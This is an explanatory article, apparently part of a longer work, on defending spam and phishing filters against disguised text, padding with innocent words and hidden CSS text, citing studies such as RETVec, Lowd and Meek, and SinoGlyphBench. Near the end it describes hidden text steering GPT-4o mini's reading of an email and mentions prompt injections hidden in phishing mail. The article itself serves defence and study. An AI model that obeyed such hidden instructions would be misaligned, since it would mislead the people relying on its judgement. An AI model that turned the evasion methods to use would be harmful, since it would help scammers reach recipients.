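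For training, Bursztein and colleagues combined word lists from 157 languages into 88.8 million distinct words and added another 10% as strings of random characters. They made 20 copies of each and altered 16 of them, using 22 kinds of change, including deletions, swapped neighbours, keyboard slips, homoglyphs and added emoji. An altered copy had at most four changes, affecting no more than a quarter of its length. Each word in a training batch appeared in two versions. Training adjusted the network so that its representations of the two versions moved closer together and those of different words moved apart. Training used no information about spam, so the same network can serve any classifier.

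Cleaning the text first would probably still help, although Google advertises RETVec as needing no preprocessing. RETVec embeds each word separately, so "fun ding" still reaches the classifier as two words. If the software splits words only at spaces, a spammer can write "f...u...n...d...i...n...g", which pushes the last three letters beyond the 16-character limit. Apart from emoji, the characters inserted during training came from Unicode's first 65,536 codes, which don't include the tag characters used in the 2026 loan campaign.

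### Random typos and deliberate attacks

Bursztein and colleagues trained the same classifiers with several ways of turning text into numbers, to sort articles from AG News, a news collection, into four topics. These ways included SentencePiece, a widely used tokeniser; fastText, which uses character n-grams; and RETVec's 384 bits without the trained network. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over three types of classifier, as the amount of random typos in the text increases.

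| Words with a typo | SentencePiece | fastText | RETVec, bits only | RETVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
| 20% | 89.9% | 91.6% | 89.6% | 91.6% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 87.8% | 85.5% | 89.9% |
| All | 51.5% | 59.7% | 68.5% | 81.2% |

RETVec performs as well as fastText when one word in five has a typo, and clearly better when the text is heavily misspelled. FastText also did badly on two multilingual collections, so RETVec is the safer choice for mail in many languages.

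The team then attacked a small BERT model on 1,000 articles, using three programs that try character changes until the model gives a wrong answer. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Attack | SentencePiece | fastText | RETVec, bits only | RETVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruthi and colleagues' | 21.2% | 13.1% | 11.6% | 9.7% |
| TextBugger | 96.9% | 75.3% | 66.9% | 67.9% |
| DeepWordBug | 95.9% | 80.5% | 58.2% | 56.8% |
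| Average | 71.3% | 56.3% | 45.6% | 44.8% |

Results varied widely around the 44.8% average. Pruthi and colleagues' attack, which makes only a few changes inside words, rarely beat RETVec, while TextBugger succeeded two times out of three.

The two tables also show that training helped much more with typos than with attacks. When every word contained a typo, the trained network was almost 13 points more accurate than the bits alone, but it lowered the attacks' success rate by less than one point. Nearly all the protection against attacks came from reading characters instead of looking up tokens. Training on random misspellings teaches the network where to place typical misspellings, but an attack can keep searching until it finds an unusual one.

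### How to read Gmail's 38%

Bursztein and colleagues also replaced SentencePiece with RETVec in a transformer that forms part of Google's spam filter. At a false positive rate of 0.80%, recall rose by about 0.51 percentage points, and the new model caught 38% of the spam that the old one had missed. These two figures are enough to work out how much each model missed:

old miss rate = 0.51 / 0.38 ≈ 1.34%

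new miss rate = 1.34 − 0.51 ≈ 0.83%

Out of 10,000 spam messages, the old model would have missed about 134 and the new one about 83.

Google announced that adding RETVec to Gmail had improved the spam detection rate by 38%. This figure makes sense as the share of previously missed spam that the new model catches. It can't be the rise in recall, since a model that already catches 98.7% of spam can gain only 1.3 points.

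Google also reported 19.4% fewer false positives. Android Central's *Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* adds that missed spam fell by nearly 18%, which doesn't match a fall of 38%. The figures may differ because Google held false positives constant in the test, so the whole improvement went into catching spam, while the released filter may have used part of it to reduce false positives.

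RETVec also let Google use a smaller transformer, so Gmail's classifier now needs 83% less time on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. On ordinary processors, however, RETVec used more than four times as much total processor time as SentencePiece to convert a collection of product reviews, though it finished sooner because it spread the work over more processor cores.

RETVec removed more than a third of a production model's misses, but attacks that searched for misspellings still fooled a news classifier using it almost half the time. The spam in Google's test came from senders who had been trying to get past earlier filters, and it was not tailored to RETVec. An attacker on the news classifier could try one spelling after another and see the result each time. A spammer can't easily do that with Gmail, and success rates on news topics don't carry over to spam. But Google has published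 RETVec's code and trained network, so an attacker can look for spellings of "funding" whose embeddings are far from the original's without sending any email, then try only the best ones on Gmail.

### One code for words that are easily confused

RETVec makes it likely that a misspelled word's vector is close to the original's. Jones and colleagues, in *Robust Encodings*, ensure this for many words by giving the same code to words that are easily confused with each other. The classifier sees only the codes, so a misspelling that leaves the code unchanged can't affect its answer.

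Jones and colleagues assume an attacker who can insert, delete or replace one letter in every word, or swap two neighbouring letters, but can't change the first or last letter. Both "funding" and "finding" can become "fnding". Since "fnding" can have only one code, it will have the wrong code for one of the two words if their codes differ. Jones and colleagues assign such a misspelling to the more common word, so a spammer who writes "fnding" for "funding" benefits if "finding" is more common.

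One remedy is to give both words the same code, but other words then need that code too. "Feeding" needs it because "funding" and "feeding" can both become "fueding", and "feeling" needs it because it is one edit from "feeding". Suppose that these four words are the whole vocabulary and that the invented counts below show how often each occurs in equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail.

| Words sharing a code with "funding" | Uses in spam | Uses in legitimate mail | Weight of the code | Misspelling that may get another code |
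|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 | +2.1 | fnding |
| finding | 9 | 3 | +1.1 | fueding |
| finding, feeding, feeling | 10 | 10 | 0 | none |

With all four words in one group, no permitted misspelling of "funding" has any effect, but the word no longer helps to identify spam either. Jones and colleagues call the two qualities *stability* and *fidelity*. Stability is high when a word's misspellings lead to few different codes, and fidelity is high when common words keep codes of their own. They form groups by trying to maximise

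γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Their program starts with every word in its own group. It repeatedly merges the two groups whose union raises the total most, and stops when no merger raises it. At γ = 0 the result is the coarsest grouping, in which all words linked by a chain of shared misspellings have one code. At γ = 1 every word stays separate. They used 0.3, which gave the best worst-case accuracy on a set of film reviews.

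To use the codes with BERT, they replaced each word with the most common word in its group, so the loan offer might reach the model as "Fast feeling approved". They then trained BERT on the rewritten text. The table shows average accuracy on six language tasks.

| System | Unaltered text | Text under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT with Pruthi and colleagues' corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% |
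| BERT with the coarsest groups | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| BERT with balanced groups | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The attack on plain BERT and the corrector was a limited search, so their true worst-case accuracy is probably lower. The figures for the shared codes are the exact worst case, because a program can try every sequence of codes that the permitted misspellings produce. The sentence "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million permitted misspellings, but they produce few different sequences. With balanced groups, two thirds of the film reviews had only one possible sequence.

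The guarantee lowers accuracy on unaltered text by 10.1 points and raises accuracy under attack by at least 64.7. By the break-even formula, a / (a + b), it improves overall accuracy once more than about 13.5% of inputs come from an attacker this thorough. Few bulk filters face that many, and RETVec showed no such loss in Google's test. The guarantee also covers only the permitted edits, which do not include a homoglyph, an inserted space or a changed first letter, unless an earlier cleaning step reverses the change.

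The accuracy lost depends heavily on which edits the defender has to allow. When the attacker could only rearrange the letters inside each word, the coarsest grouping kept 81.4% accuracy in the worst case, compared with 15.7% for plain BERT when the attacker searched for damaging edits. Few English words differ only in the order of their inner letters, as "trial" and "trail" do, so the groups stay small and most words keep their meaning.

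### Reading bytes

A classifier can also read a message one *byte* at a time instead of word by word. Computers store a plain letter as one byte, a Cyrillic letter as two and a tag character as four. A byte-level model therefore receives every letter of "funding" in order, even if a spammer has inserted other characters between them. But it has to learn from the bytes what a word is, and its input is much longer. The loan offer has only five words but 34 bytes.

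In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026), Edman and Fraser measured both effects with small language models trained to manipulate letters, for example by inserting a character into a word. When trained on these exercises alone, the larger of two byte-level models scored 97.5%, and a comparable model with ordinary tokens scored 46.4%. When the exercises made up only 1% of the training data, the scores were 55.8% and 33.1%. The model with ordinary tokens ran 3.6 times as fast as the byte-level model at the larger size and 2.8 times as fast at the smaller size.

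Many recent designs try to get both advantages by reading bytes, combining them into words for most of the processing, and returning to bytes at the end. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) reports that such models, with up to 7 billion parameters, match token-based ones on ordinary tasks and are considerably more robust to altered text. Edman and Fraser found that performance depends on how the byte-level and word-level processing are arranged. The design closest to well-known existing models, which does most of its word-level processing in one long block, scored 17.8% on the mixed training data, worse than a model using ordinary tokens. Alternating between bytes and words throughout the model raised the score to 44.3% at the same speed.

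Rearranging letters on request is harder than recognising a misspelled word, so these scores probably understate how well the combined designs would do in a spam filter. A spam filter is also likely to need the speed of these designs, because it has to handle every incoming message.

A change that needs less compute is to keep the tokens and add their spelling. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* describes combining each token's usual embedding with embeddings of its first 16 bytes, marked by position. The model can then use the letters in "fund", "n" and "ig" directly, with almost no extra compute, though it still has to put the three tokens together.

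Models that split text differently also tend to fail on different messages. Salman and colleagues cite research showing that the tokeniser matters more than the model's design or size to whether a text that fools one model also fools another. They therefore combined classifiers with different tokenisers and flagged a message if any one of them did. False positives add up under this rule, so three classifiers that each wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate mail may together wrongly flag as much as 1.5%.

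### Chinese characters that look or sound alike

Chinese words are often one or two characters long, so a single substitution can change half a word or more. Perhaps for this reason, Bursztein and colleagues found that RETVec placed altered words slightly farther from their originals in Chinese than in other languages. Spammers can also replace a character with one of many that sound the same. In 微信 (*Wēixìn*, the messaging service WeChat), for example, they can replace 微 with 薇, which also looks similar. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025) describes the growing use of such sound-alikes in offensive posts.

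Wang, Xu and Pan (2025), in *GCC-Spam*, build on a detector from 2022 that compares characters by shape and sound. One short code describes a character's structure and number of strokes, and another its pronunciation, including the tone. The similarity of two characters is the larger of the two scores:

sim(a, b) = max(similarity in shape, similarity in sound)

Taking the maximum lets a substitute count as similar if it resembles the original in just one respect, which is also enough for a reader to recognize the character. The detector then replaces each character's embedding with an average of the embeddings of all sufficiently similar characters, weighted by how common each one is.

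Suppose three characters all resemble each other, occur 6, 3 and 1 times, and have single-number embeddings of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. Each is given the average weighted by frequency, (6 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.64. Swapping one for another then changes nothing, but the classifier can no longer distinguish them, much as with the shared codes. The comparison would presumably miss an abbreviation such as "Vx" for WeChat, because it contains no Chinese characters.

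GCC-Spam adds a second network, which rewrites spam with similar characters to fool the detector, and a training step that pulls messages of the same class together. It was 97.5% accurate, compared with 94.0% for the older detector. It wrongly flagged 3.6% of legitimate messages, down from 13%, while recall rose by only about a point.

This is weaker evidence for character similarity than it seems. The older detector already used the similarity scores, so the difference measures only the effect of the additions. The two test sets also differed in size (16,007 and 8,004 messages). When the researchers instead gave the older detector extra training examples written by a language model, it reached 97.2%. The test also mixed plain and disguised messages, so the results don't show how much disguising a message lowers accuracy.

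### Large language models

Large language models train on so much misspelled text that they can often interpret it without special preparation. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews comparisons in which GPT-4, released in 2023, was the most robust model and came close to human performance on misspelled text. Large language models can also handle text that is split into unusual units. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters lost only 2.0 and 3.6 points on two tests when it had to read Chinese text one character at a time, though the characters themselves were correct.

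Disguised characters are harder to handle. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) altered Chinese posts by splitting characters into their parts, so that 加 became 力口, or by building them from foreign symbols, such as the Japanese カロ. Two people who saw the altered characters without context identified 99% of them. Twelve language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, sorted the posts into hostile, abusive, harmless and unclear.

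Of the posts the models classified correctly before alteration, they still classified 75.7% correctly afterwards. The share of harmful posts they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other posts they wrongly called harmful rose by 4.7. Overall accuracy fell by 5.0 points, because many wrong answers also became right. On a smaller part of the data, accuracy on unaltered posts was about 65%. If accuracy was the same across all the data, about 16% of all decisions went from right to wrong and 11% from wrong to right. Much of the effect therefore seems to be instability on posts that were already hard to classify. Altering only the unimportant words still made 18.4% of the correct decisions wrong, compared with 22.7% for altering only the important ones.

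Warning the models about disguised characters helped little. On text with foreign symbols, it raised the share of correct decisions they kept from 76.2% to 77.6%. Showing them the post as an image raised it to 80.7%, but made split characters harder to read. The posts were insults rather than spam, and newer models may do better. Still, a defender shouldn't assume that a model that reads typing errors easily will also read disguised characters.

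The cost of classifying email with a language model depends on how much email there is. Malik, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *JEV vs. LLMs*, ran 1,500 emails through three language models at $0.03 to $0.10 per thousand emails, and each answer took a little over a second. A company that receives 10,000 emails a day would pay about a dollar a day at most. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, according to Wen (2024) in *Email scams surge over the holiday*. If each received 20 emails a day, the bill would be $1.6 to $5.1 million a day, though Google would pay less to run its own model. The test kept costs down by giving the models only details such as the sender, the subject line and a count of spelling errors, not the message itself.

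Without the message, none of the systems was accurate enough to block mail by itself. The best was Jev 1.13, a cheaper model that returns only a label and a confidence value. It caught 98% of the phishing emails, but its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 290 of the 760 legitimate ones, or 38%.

Running a language model on one's own hardware can be slow. In *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025), one with 14 billion parameters took about six hours to classify a set of emails. A random forest took a few seconds and was about 98% accurate.

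Malik and colleagues and *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* both suggest letting a cheap classifier handle most messages and passing only the difficult ones to a language model. Sending the model 2% of Gmail's assumed volume would cut the daily bill to between $32,000 and $102,000. However, the classifier may misjudge which messages are difficult. The loan offer with "fun ding" scored 1.8 against a threshold of 3.0, so a cheap filter might confidently deliver it without passing it to the language model.

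Gmail can review such messages when users report them. It has a language model trained on phishing, malware and spam, and Wen says the model reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than before. The review comes too late for the people who reported the offer, but Gmail can still block copies sent later.

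## Resisting innocent text added to a bad message

A spelling corrector can't stop a good-word attack, because the sender has spelled every word correctly. The padded loan offer still contains all the words that suggest spam, but the innocent words in "Meeting minutes attached, thanks" offset them and lower the score from 4.3 to 2.7.

### How many words it takes

Lowd and Meek tested good word attacks on email that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages, one using naive Bayes and the other using maximum entropy, which here amounts to logistic regression. With both set to wrongly flag 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam. But it relied more heavily on individual words. Adding its strongest good word to a typical blocked message lowered the spam score by 63% of the amount needed to get the message through, compared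 with 13% for the naive Bayes filter.

A spammer who can't test messages on the filter has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already been adding them. Common English words helped, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them to get half of the blocked spam through. Words that were much more common in ordinary English than in spam worked far better. When these were chosen using news articles, 112 were enough against naive Bayes, but the same attack took 735 against the maximum entropy filter, for which news articles were the worst source. The spammer would therefore still have needed some luck in choosing a source.

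A spammer with an account behind the filter can test words instead. Lowd and Meek's method starts with one legitimate message and one blocked message. The spammer removes words from the legitimate message and then adds words from the blocked message, one at a time, until the filter blocks the result. This message is barely over the threshold, so a single good word is usually enough to get it through. The spammer tries dictionary words on it one by one and keeps those that work. To find the strongest, the spammer first adds a word that suggests spam, so only good words that outweigh it get the message through.

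The table shows how many added words got half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, no testing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Testing, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Testing, strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The more accurate filter was much easier to beat once the spammer could test messages against it. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable for a spammer to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

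The only defence they found effective was frequent retraining. They padded spam with words drawn at random from a list of 1,000, stopping as soon as the message passed. With the strongest words, this cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99.9% for maximum entropy. They then padded the spam in a set of 5,000 recent messages the same way, and retrained both filters with several copies of that set added. Afterwards, each filter blocked almost exactly as much padded spam as it had plain spam before the attack.

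However, the padding in the test and the retraining data came from the same list. A spammer with a new list would have faced a filter that had not been trained on it. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that they were assuming, and hoping, that defenders could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

### The dispute over random words

Wittel and Wu had run a smaller test the year before. They took one short spam message advertising a spyware remover and made 1,000 padded versions of it at each of several lengths. The filter CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can label a message spam, legitimate or unsure, labelled 943 of the 1,000 versions legitimate when the padding was 100 common English words. When the padding was 100 words from a dictionary, it labelled none legitimate and 978 unsure. With 400 dictionary words, it labelled 858 legitimate. After training on the original message,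 SpamBayes still labelled 735 of the versions with common words legitimate.

Filter makers disagreed about whether such attacks worked. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that their opinions matched their products. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said that added words could defeat Bayesian filters, while Process Software and Paul Graham, whose filters were Bayesian, said they couldn't. Graham-Cumming had a Bayesian filter of his own, POPFile, but his results were mixed. Only 0.04% of short spam messages padded with random words got past it, but after sending 10,000 test messages to a single user, he found a small set of words that did work. He used remote images to detect when the user opened a message, so blocking them would have stopped him.

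Random dictionary words failed against every filter in these tests except SpamBayes, and critics of the SpamBayes result pointed out that Wittel and Wu's messages had very little header information, on which most Bayesian filters rely heavily. Words chosen because they appear in legitimate mail are a more serious threat. Graham argued that the best ones are the names of a recipient's friends and terms from the recipient's work, which a spammer can't know. That may well protect a filter trained on one person's mail, as his was. But Lowd and Meek's filters were trained on mail from many Hotmail users, so a single word list could work against all of them.

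### Judging a message by its worst part

Padding works because the filter adds up evidence from the whole message. In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) split each message into segments and treated it as spam if at least one segment was spam. The training labels cover only whole messages, so the filter has to learn which segments are responsible. Researchers had developed this approach, *multiple instance learning*, to predict which drugs would work. A molecule can take several shapes, and it counts as active if any one of them binds to the target protein.

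If pᵢ is the probability that segment i is spam, the probability for the message is

P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The invented filter's scores are logarithms of odds, so they convert to probabilities. The threshold of 3.0 corresponds to 95.3%.

| Message | Score as a whole | First sentence | Second sentence | P(spam) when split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast funding approved, reply today. Meeting minutes attached, thanks. | 2.7, passes | 4.3 (98.7%) | −1.6 (16.8%) | 98.9%, blocked |
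| Funding approved, reply today. Meeting minutes attached, thanks. | 2.1, passes | 3.7 (97.6%) | −1.6 (16.8%) | 98.0%, blocked |

The first message is the padded loan offer. However many good words the spammer adds to the second sentence, the spam probability can't fall below the 98.7% set by the first sentence. In the second message, a charity's treasurer writes to colleagues about a grant. The ordinary filter delivers it because the mention of minutes offsets the mention of funding, but the filter that splits messages blocks it.

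The filter can block a long legitimate message even when no passage is suspicious. If a newsletter has ten segments and each has a 30% probability of being spam, the formula gives 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97.2%, and the filter blocks it. Adding up the segments' scores would instead rate the newsletter as clearly legitimate. Jorgensen and colleagues used only two or three segments per message, which limits this effect.

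The researchers compared four ways of splitting a message. The simplest cuts it in half. The most successful method sorts the words into three groups (typical of spam, neutral and typical of legitimate mail), regardless of where they appear. They tested the filters on 36,674 emails from a public collection, always training on older mail than they tested on, and padded a random half of the spam. The table shows the AUC.

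| Filter | No padding | 50 good words | 500 good words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.981 | 0.928 | 0.702 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.976 | 0.816 | 0.611 |
| Split into halves | 0.966 | 0.943 | 0.762 |
| Split by type of word | 0.946 | 0.940 | 0.933 |

Without padding, splitting by type of word ranked 5.4% of pairs of spam and legitimate messages in the wrong order, compared with 1.9% for logistic regression. Since the legitimate mail stayed the same, each AUC in the last two columns is the average of the AUCs for plain and padded spam. With 500 added words, logistic regression therefore scored about 0.42 on the padded spam alone, which is worse than guessing, while splitting scored 0.92. By the break-even formula, splitting is better once about 7% of spam carries 500 good words, or once about 37% carries 50.

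Jorgensen and colleagues also measured recall with the threshold set so that 90% of flagged messages were spam. Adding 500 words cut recall from 98.6% to 56.7% for logistic regression, but only from 96.3% to 92.7% for the filter that splits messages by type of word. However, about two thirds of the collection was spam, so before any words were added, both filters must have wrongly flagged roughly a fifth of legitimate messages. A filter in real use can wrongly flag only a tiny fraction of them, and messages like the treasurer's make that limit harder to meet for a filter that splits.

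An attacker who knows how the filter splits messages can also adapt. Scattering the 500 good words through the message, instead of adding them at the end, lowered the recall of the filter that cut messages in half from 67.3% to 50.6%. It didn't affect the filter that split messages by type of word, because that method ignores position. In the most extreme test, the attacker knew exactly which words the filter used and added all the good ones to every spam message. The filter that split by type of word still had a recall of 74.3%, compared with 5.7% for logistic regression. Even so, Jorgensen and colleagues considered every filter defeated for practical purposes.

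### Giving good words less credit

A less drastic change is to spread the weight over many words so that no single word counts for much. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) describes one such method, from *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* (Kolcz and Teo, 2009). It keeps the weights as even as possible during training. In the invented filter, "meeting", "minutes" and "attached" together take 1.4 off the loan offer's score, enough to get it through. If no good word could take off more than 0.2, the spammer would need at least seven to get the same reduction.

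Lowd and Meek tried something similar by training a maximum entropy filter with its weights held closer to zero. Attacks then needed 60 to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes, and they expected flattening the weights further to make it less accurate on ordinary mail. Evenly spread weights also require the filter to store and check more words. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) describes this trade-off between security and sparsity. Sparse models give most words a weight of zero, so they run faster and are easier to interpret. The benefit of even weights depends on whether readers can see the added words, because a spammer may hesitate to add another hundred visible words but has little reason to limit hidden ones.

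A designer can instead cap the total that good words can subtract from a message's score. With a cap of 1.0, the padded loan offer scores 3.3 however many good words it contains, so the filter blocks it. The treasurer's message scores 2.7 and still gets through. In general, if the threshold is T and the cap is C, padding can't get a message through if its bad words add up to T + C or more. Spam whose bad words score between 3.0 and 4.0 can still get past this filter. Lowering the cap narrows that range but blocks more honest mail, including the treasurer's message once the cap falls to 0.7.

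Another option is to treat common words as neutral, since a spammer could guess them. Graham-Cumming describes this proposal by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, in which only words particular to the recipient count in a message's favour. This suits a personal filter better than one that serves millions of people with different vocabularies.

Fleshman and colleagues trained a logistic regression that could not give any word a negative weight, so adding words could never lower a message's spam score. They still used legitimate mail in training to decide how much evidence of spam the filter should require. They tested the filter on two public collections of email, assuming the attacker knew all the weights.

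| Collection | Good words that got all spam past the ordinary filter | Accuracy without an attack, ordinary filter | Accuracy without an attack, no negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 7 | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| 2007 | 4 | 99.7% | 93.6% |

Adding good words never got a message past the filter that had no negative weights, but that filter was far too inaccurate on ordinary mail to use on an inbox. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 15% of legitimate messages in the 2006 collection and about 7% in the 2007 collection, where the ordinary filter wrongly flagged about 0.2%. Jorgensen and colleagues had found a similar tradeoff when they trained a logistic regression only on words typical of spam. It was immune to padding, but its recall never exceeded 72.3%. A filter that ignores good words loses useful evidence that a message is legitimate.

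The protection also covers only added text. Misspelling "funding" still gets the offer through, so a filter with no negative weights needs the defences against misspelling too.

One way to limit the loss of accuracy is to use the restricted filter alongside an ordinary one. In late 2018, Microsoft added classifiers that ignore evidence of innocence to its antivirus software. They caught less malware overall than the ordinary classifiers, but they caught some that the others missed because attackers had added harmless features, such as a trusted digital signature. One of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else caught. These results are for files rather than messages, and Microsoft didn't say how many false positives the extra classifiers caused. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight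 Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) instead starts with a network that allows no negative weights, then loosens the restriction to recover accuracy.

### Text the reader can't see

Visible padding makes a message look strange, so many spammers hide it. Security companies call this *text salting*. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (July 2026) describes more than a million phishing emails the company had detected since April. The emails offered shoppers rewards, points or gift cards that were about to expire. Their hidden text consisted of random stories, conversation and project notes, with words such as "puppy", "training" and "rhythm".

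The senders hid this text with CSS, the code that controls an email's appearance. They used several methods at once in case one failed. For example, one instruction cropped the visible area to nothing, and another moved the text about 10,000 pixels to the left of the screen.

Lowd and Meek warned in 2005 that looking for lists of unrelated words wouldn't stop good word attacks for long, because a spammer could use a language model to turn the list into sentences. Barracuda reports that attackers now use generative AI to write the filler, which can differ in every email. Retraining a filter on last week's hidden story therefore does little to help it recognise this week's, so retraining is less useful than it was against a fixed list of words.

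Barracuda sells email security, and its report recommends its own product. The million emails are ones that Barracuda detected. The report doesn't include how many emails got past filters, or what share of all phishing used hidden text. It is good evidence that attackers think text salting is worth the trouble, but it doesn't show how well the technique works.

Independent researchers have also found hidden text in many phishing emails. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* examined 386 phishing emails that people reported to a French organisation in 2024 and found meaningful hidden text in 15% of them, including passages from news articles and Wikipedia. An email can carry a plain-text version alongside the formatted one, and in 21% of the sample the sender put the attack in the formatted version and something harmless for a filter to read in the plain version, which most recipients never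 see. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026, describes invisible text as routine.

The obvious defence is to remove hidden text before scoring. If the filter removes all of it, nothing the sender hides can affect the score, and the loan offer scores 4.3 however many hidden words it contains. Honest senders lose little, since they didn't intend readers to see their hidden text either.

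Deciding which text is hidden is difficult. Park and colleagues removed any part of an email marked with HTML's "hidden" attribute or the CSS instruction "display: none". That rule would not catch text hidden by cropping and shifting, as in the campaign Barracuda described. A classifier that reads an image of the rendered message doesn't need a list of hiding tricks, but it takes far more computation.

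A filter can also treat hidden text as evidence against the sender. *Too salty to handle*, from Cisco Talos, another email security vendor, reports that hidden content is far more common in spam than in legitimate mail. The comparison used emails that customers had reclassified, which may not be typical of mail in general. Legitimate senders also hide things, including tracking images and alternative layouts for different screen sizes, so blocking every email with hidden content would block many ordinary newsletters. A long hidden passage unrelated to the visible message is much more suspicious.

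Hidden text can mislead language detectors and language models as well as word counts. In one of Cisco Talos's examples, hidden French words in an English phishing email confused Microsoft's language detection. In another, Talos gave GPT-4o mini, a small language model, the full source of an email about an expiring password. A little hidden text changed the model's description of the email's purpose from "Request Action" to "Schedule Meeting". This is a single example with an old model, and the article gives no success rate. Giving the model only the visible text would prevent this, and would also keep out the kind of hidden instructions that *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes.

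Once a filter ignores hidden text, the spammer has to put the padding where recipients could see it, perhaps in small print far below the offer. The filter would still count that text, so it also needs a limit on how far innocent words can lower the spam score.

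## Training the classifier on attacks

The builders of a filter can also keep its design and change its training data. They can disguise old spam themselves, so that the filter learns a misspelling such as "fundnig" before spammers send it.

### Making the training data

Developers first set aside some labelled messages for testing. They then alter some of the remaining messages so that each disguise appears as often as it does in recent traffic. If 4% of spam contains a misspelled keyword and 2% an invisible character, then out of 10,000 spam messages they misspell a keyword in 400 and insert an invisible character in 200. Each altered message keeps its label because the disguise doesn't change whether it is spam. After retraining, they run the filter on the test messages both as written and disguised. If they altered copies before setting the test messages aside, a message could end up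 in the training set and its disguised copy in the test set, and the filter could pass by memorizing the message.

Training on a mixture that matches the observed attack rates lowers L_observed, the average loss on observed attacks weighted by those rates. In a training set of ten thousand messages, a disguise that appears in one message in a thousand would get only ten examples, which may be too few to learn from. The builders can instead make a hundred examples and give each a tenth of the weight of an ordinary message. This adds variety without overstating how common the disguise is.

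The builders also have to decide whether to alter legitimate messages. Suppose 5% of all messages contain a typing error, and the builders add one misspelled copy of every spam message but none of any legitimate one. Typing errors then occur in 52.5% of the training spam and still in 5% of the legitimate mail. A classifier that can recognise typing errors would learn that they are 10.5 times as common in spam, and would add about 2.4 to the score of a message that contains one. The bank's notice, "Application approved, reply today", scores 2.3 and passes. With "today" misspelled, it would score about 4.4 and the filter would block it.

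Misspelling the same share of legitimate messages as spam keeps the filter from learning that misspellings indicate spam. Adding a disguise to legitimate messages makes less sense when honest people hardly ever produce it, as with a tag character inside an English word, because that disguise is real evidence of spam and the filter should learn it.

### Which errors prepare a model for which

Deciding how strongly to alter the text, and in what ways, is harder. Much of the early evidence comes from machine translation. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained translation models on text with one kind of error and tested them on others. They scrambled all the letters of every word, replaced one letter per word with its neighbour on the keyboard, or inserted real mistakes from Wikipedia corrections and language learners' writing.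 The table shows German-to-English results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

| Errors in training | Plain text | Scrambled | Keyboard slips | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Scrambled | 33.7 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Keyboard slips | 32.9 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Real mistakes | 25.8 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| All three | 31.3 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

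Training on one kind of error protected the model almost completely against that kind but barely against others. However, training on a severe error also protected against milder versions of it. The model trained on scrambled words scored 33.4 on words with only two neighbouring letters swapped, while a model trained on those swaps scored 2.2 on scrambled words.

The score of 34.6 for real mistakes is probably too high, because the German list covered only 1,344 words and the training and test texts both drew on it, so the model had already seen many of the misspellings in the test. The model also lost nine points on plain text. Belinkov and Bisk read about 40 of the German mistakes and found that 34% followed the sound of the word and 32% left out letters, two kinds of mistake that their artificial errors did not include.

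Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) showed in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* that training on artificial errors can help a model handle real ones. They left 60% of the words intact and applied each of four changes (deleting, inserting, replacing or swapping letters) to 10%. They generated new errors for each pass through the data. Although the model was not trained on real mistakes, its score rose from 12.5 to 23.3 on German text in which 39% of the words contained one. Its score on plain text fell from 34.2 to 33.5.

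Deletions made the most difference. Leaving them out lowered the score on real mistakes to 15.0, while leaving out swaps barely changed it, at 23.1. That fits what Belinkov and Bisk found when they read the mistakes. The two studies also used different models and different amounts of noise, so the missing deletions may not explain the whole disagreement. For a spam filter, it helps to look at how senders misspell words before writing the program that imitates them.

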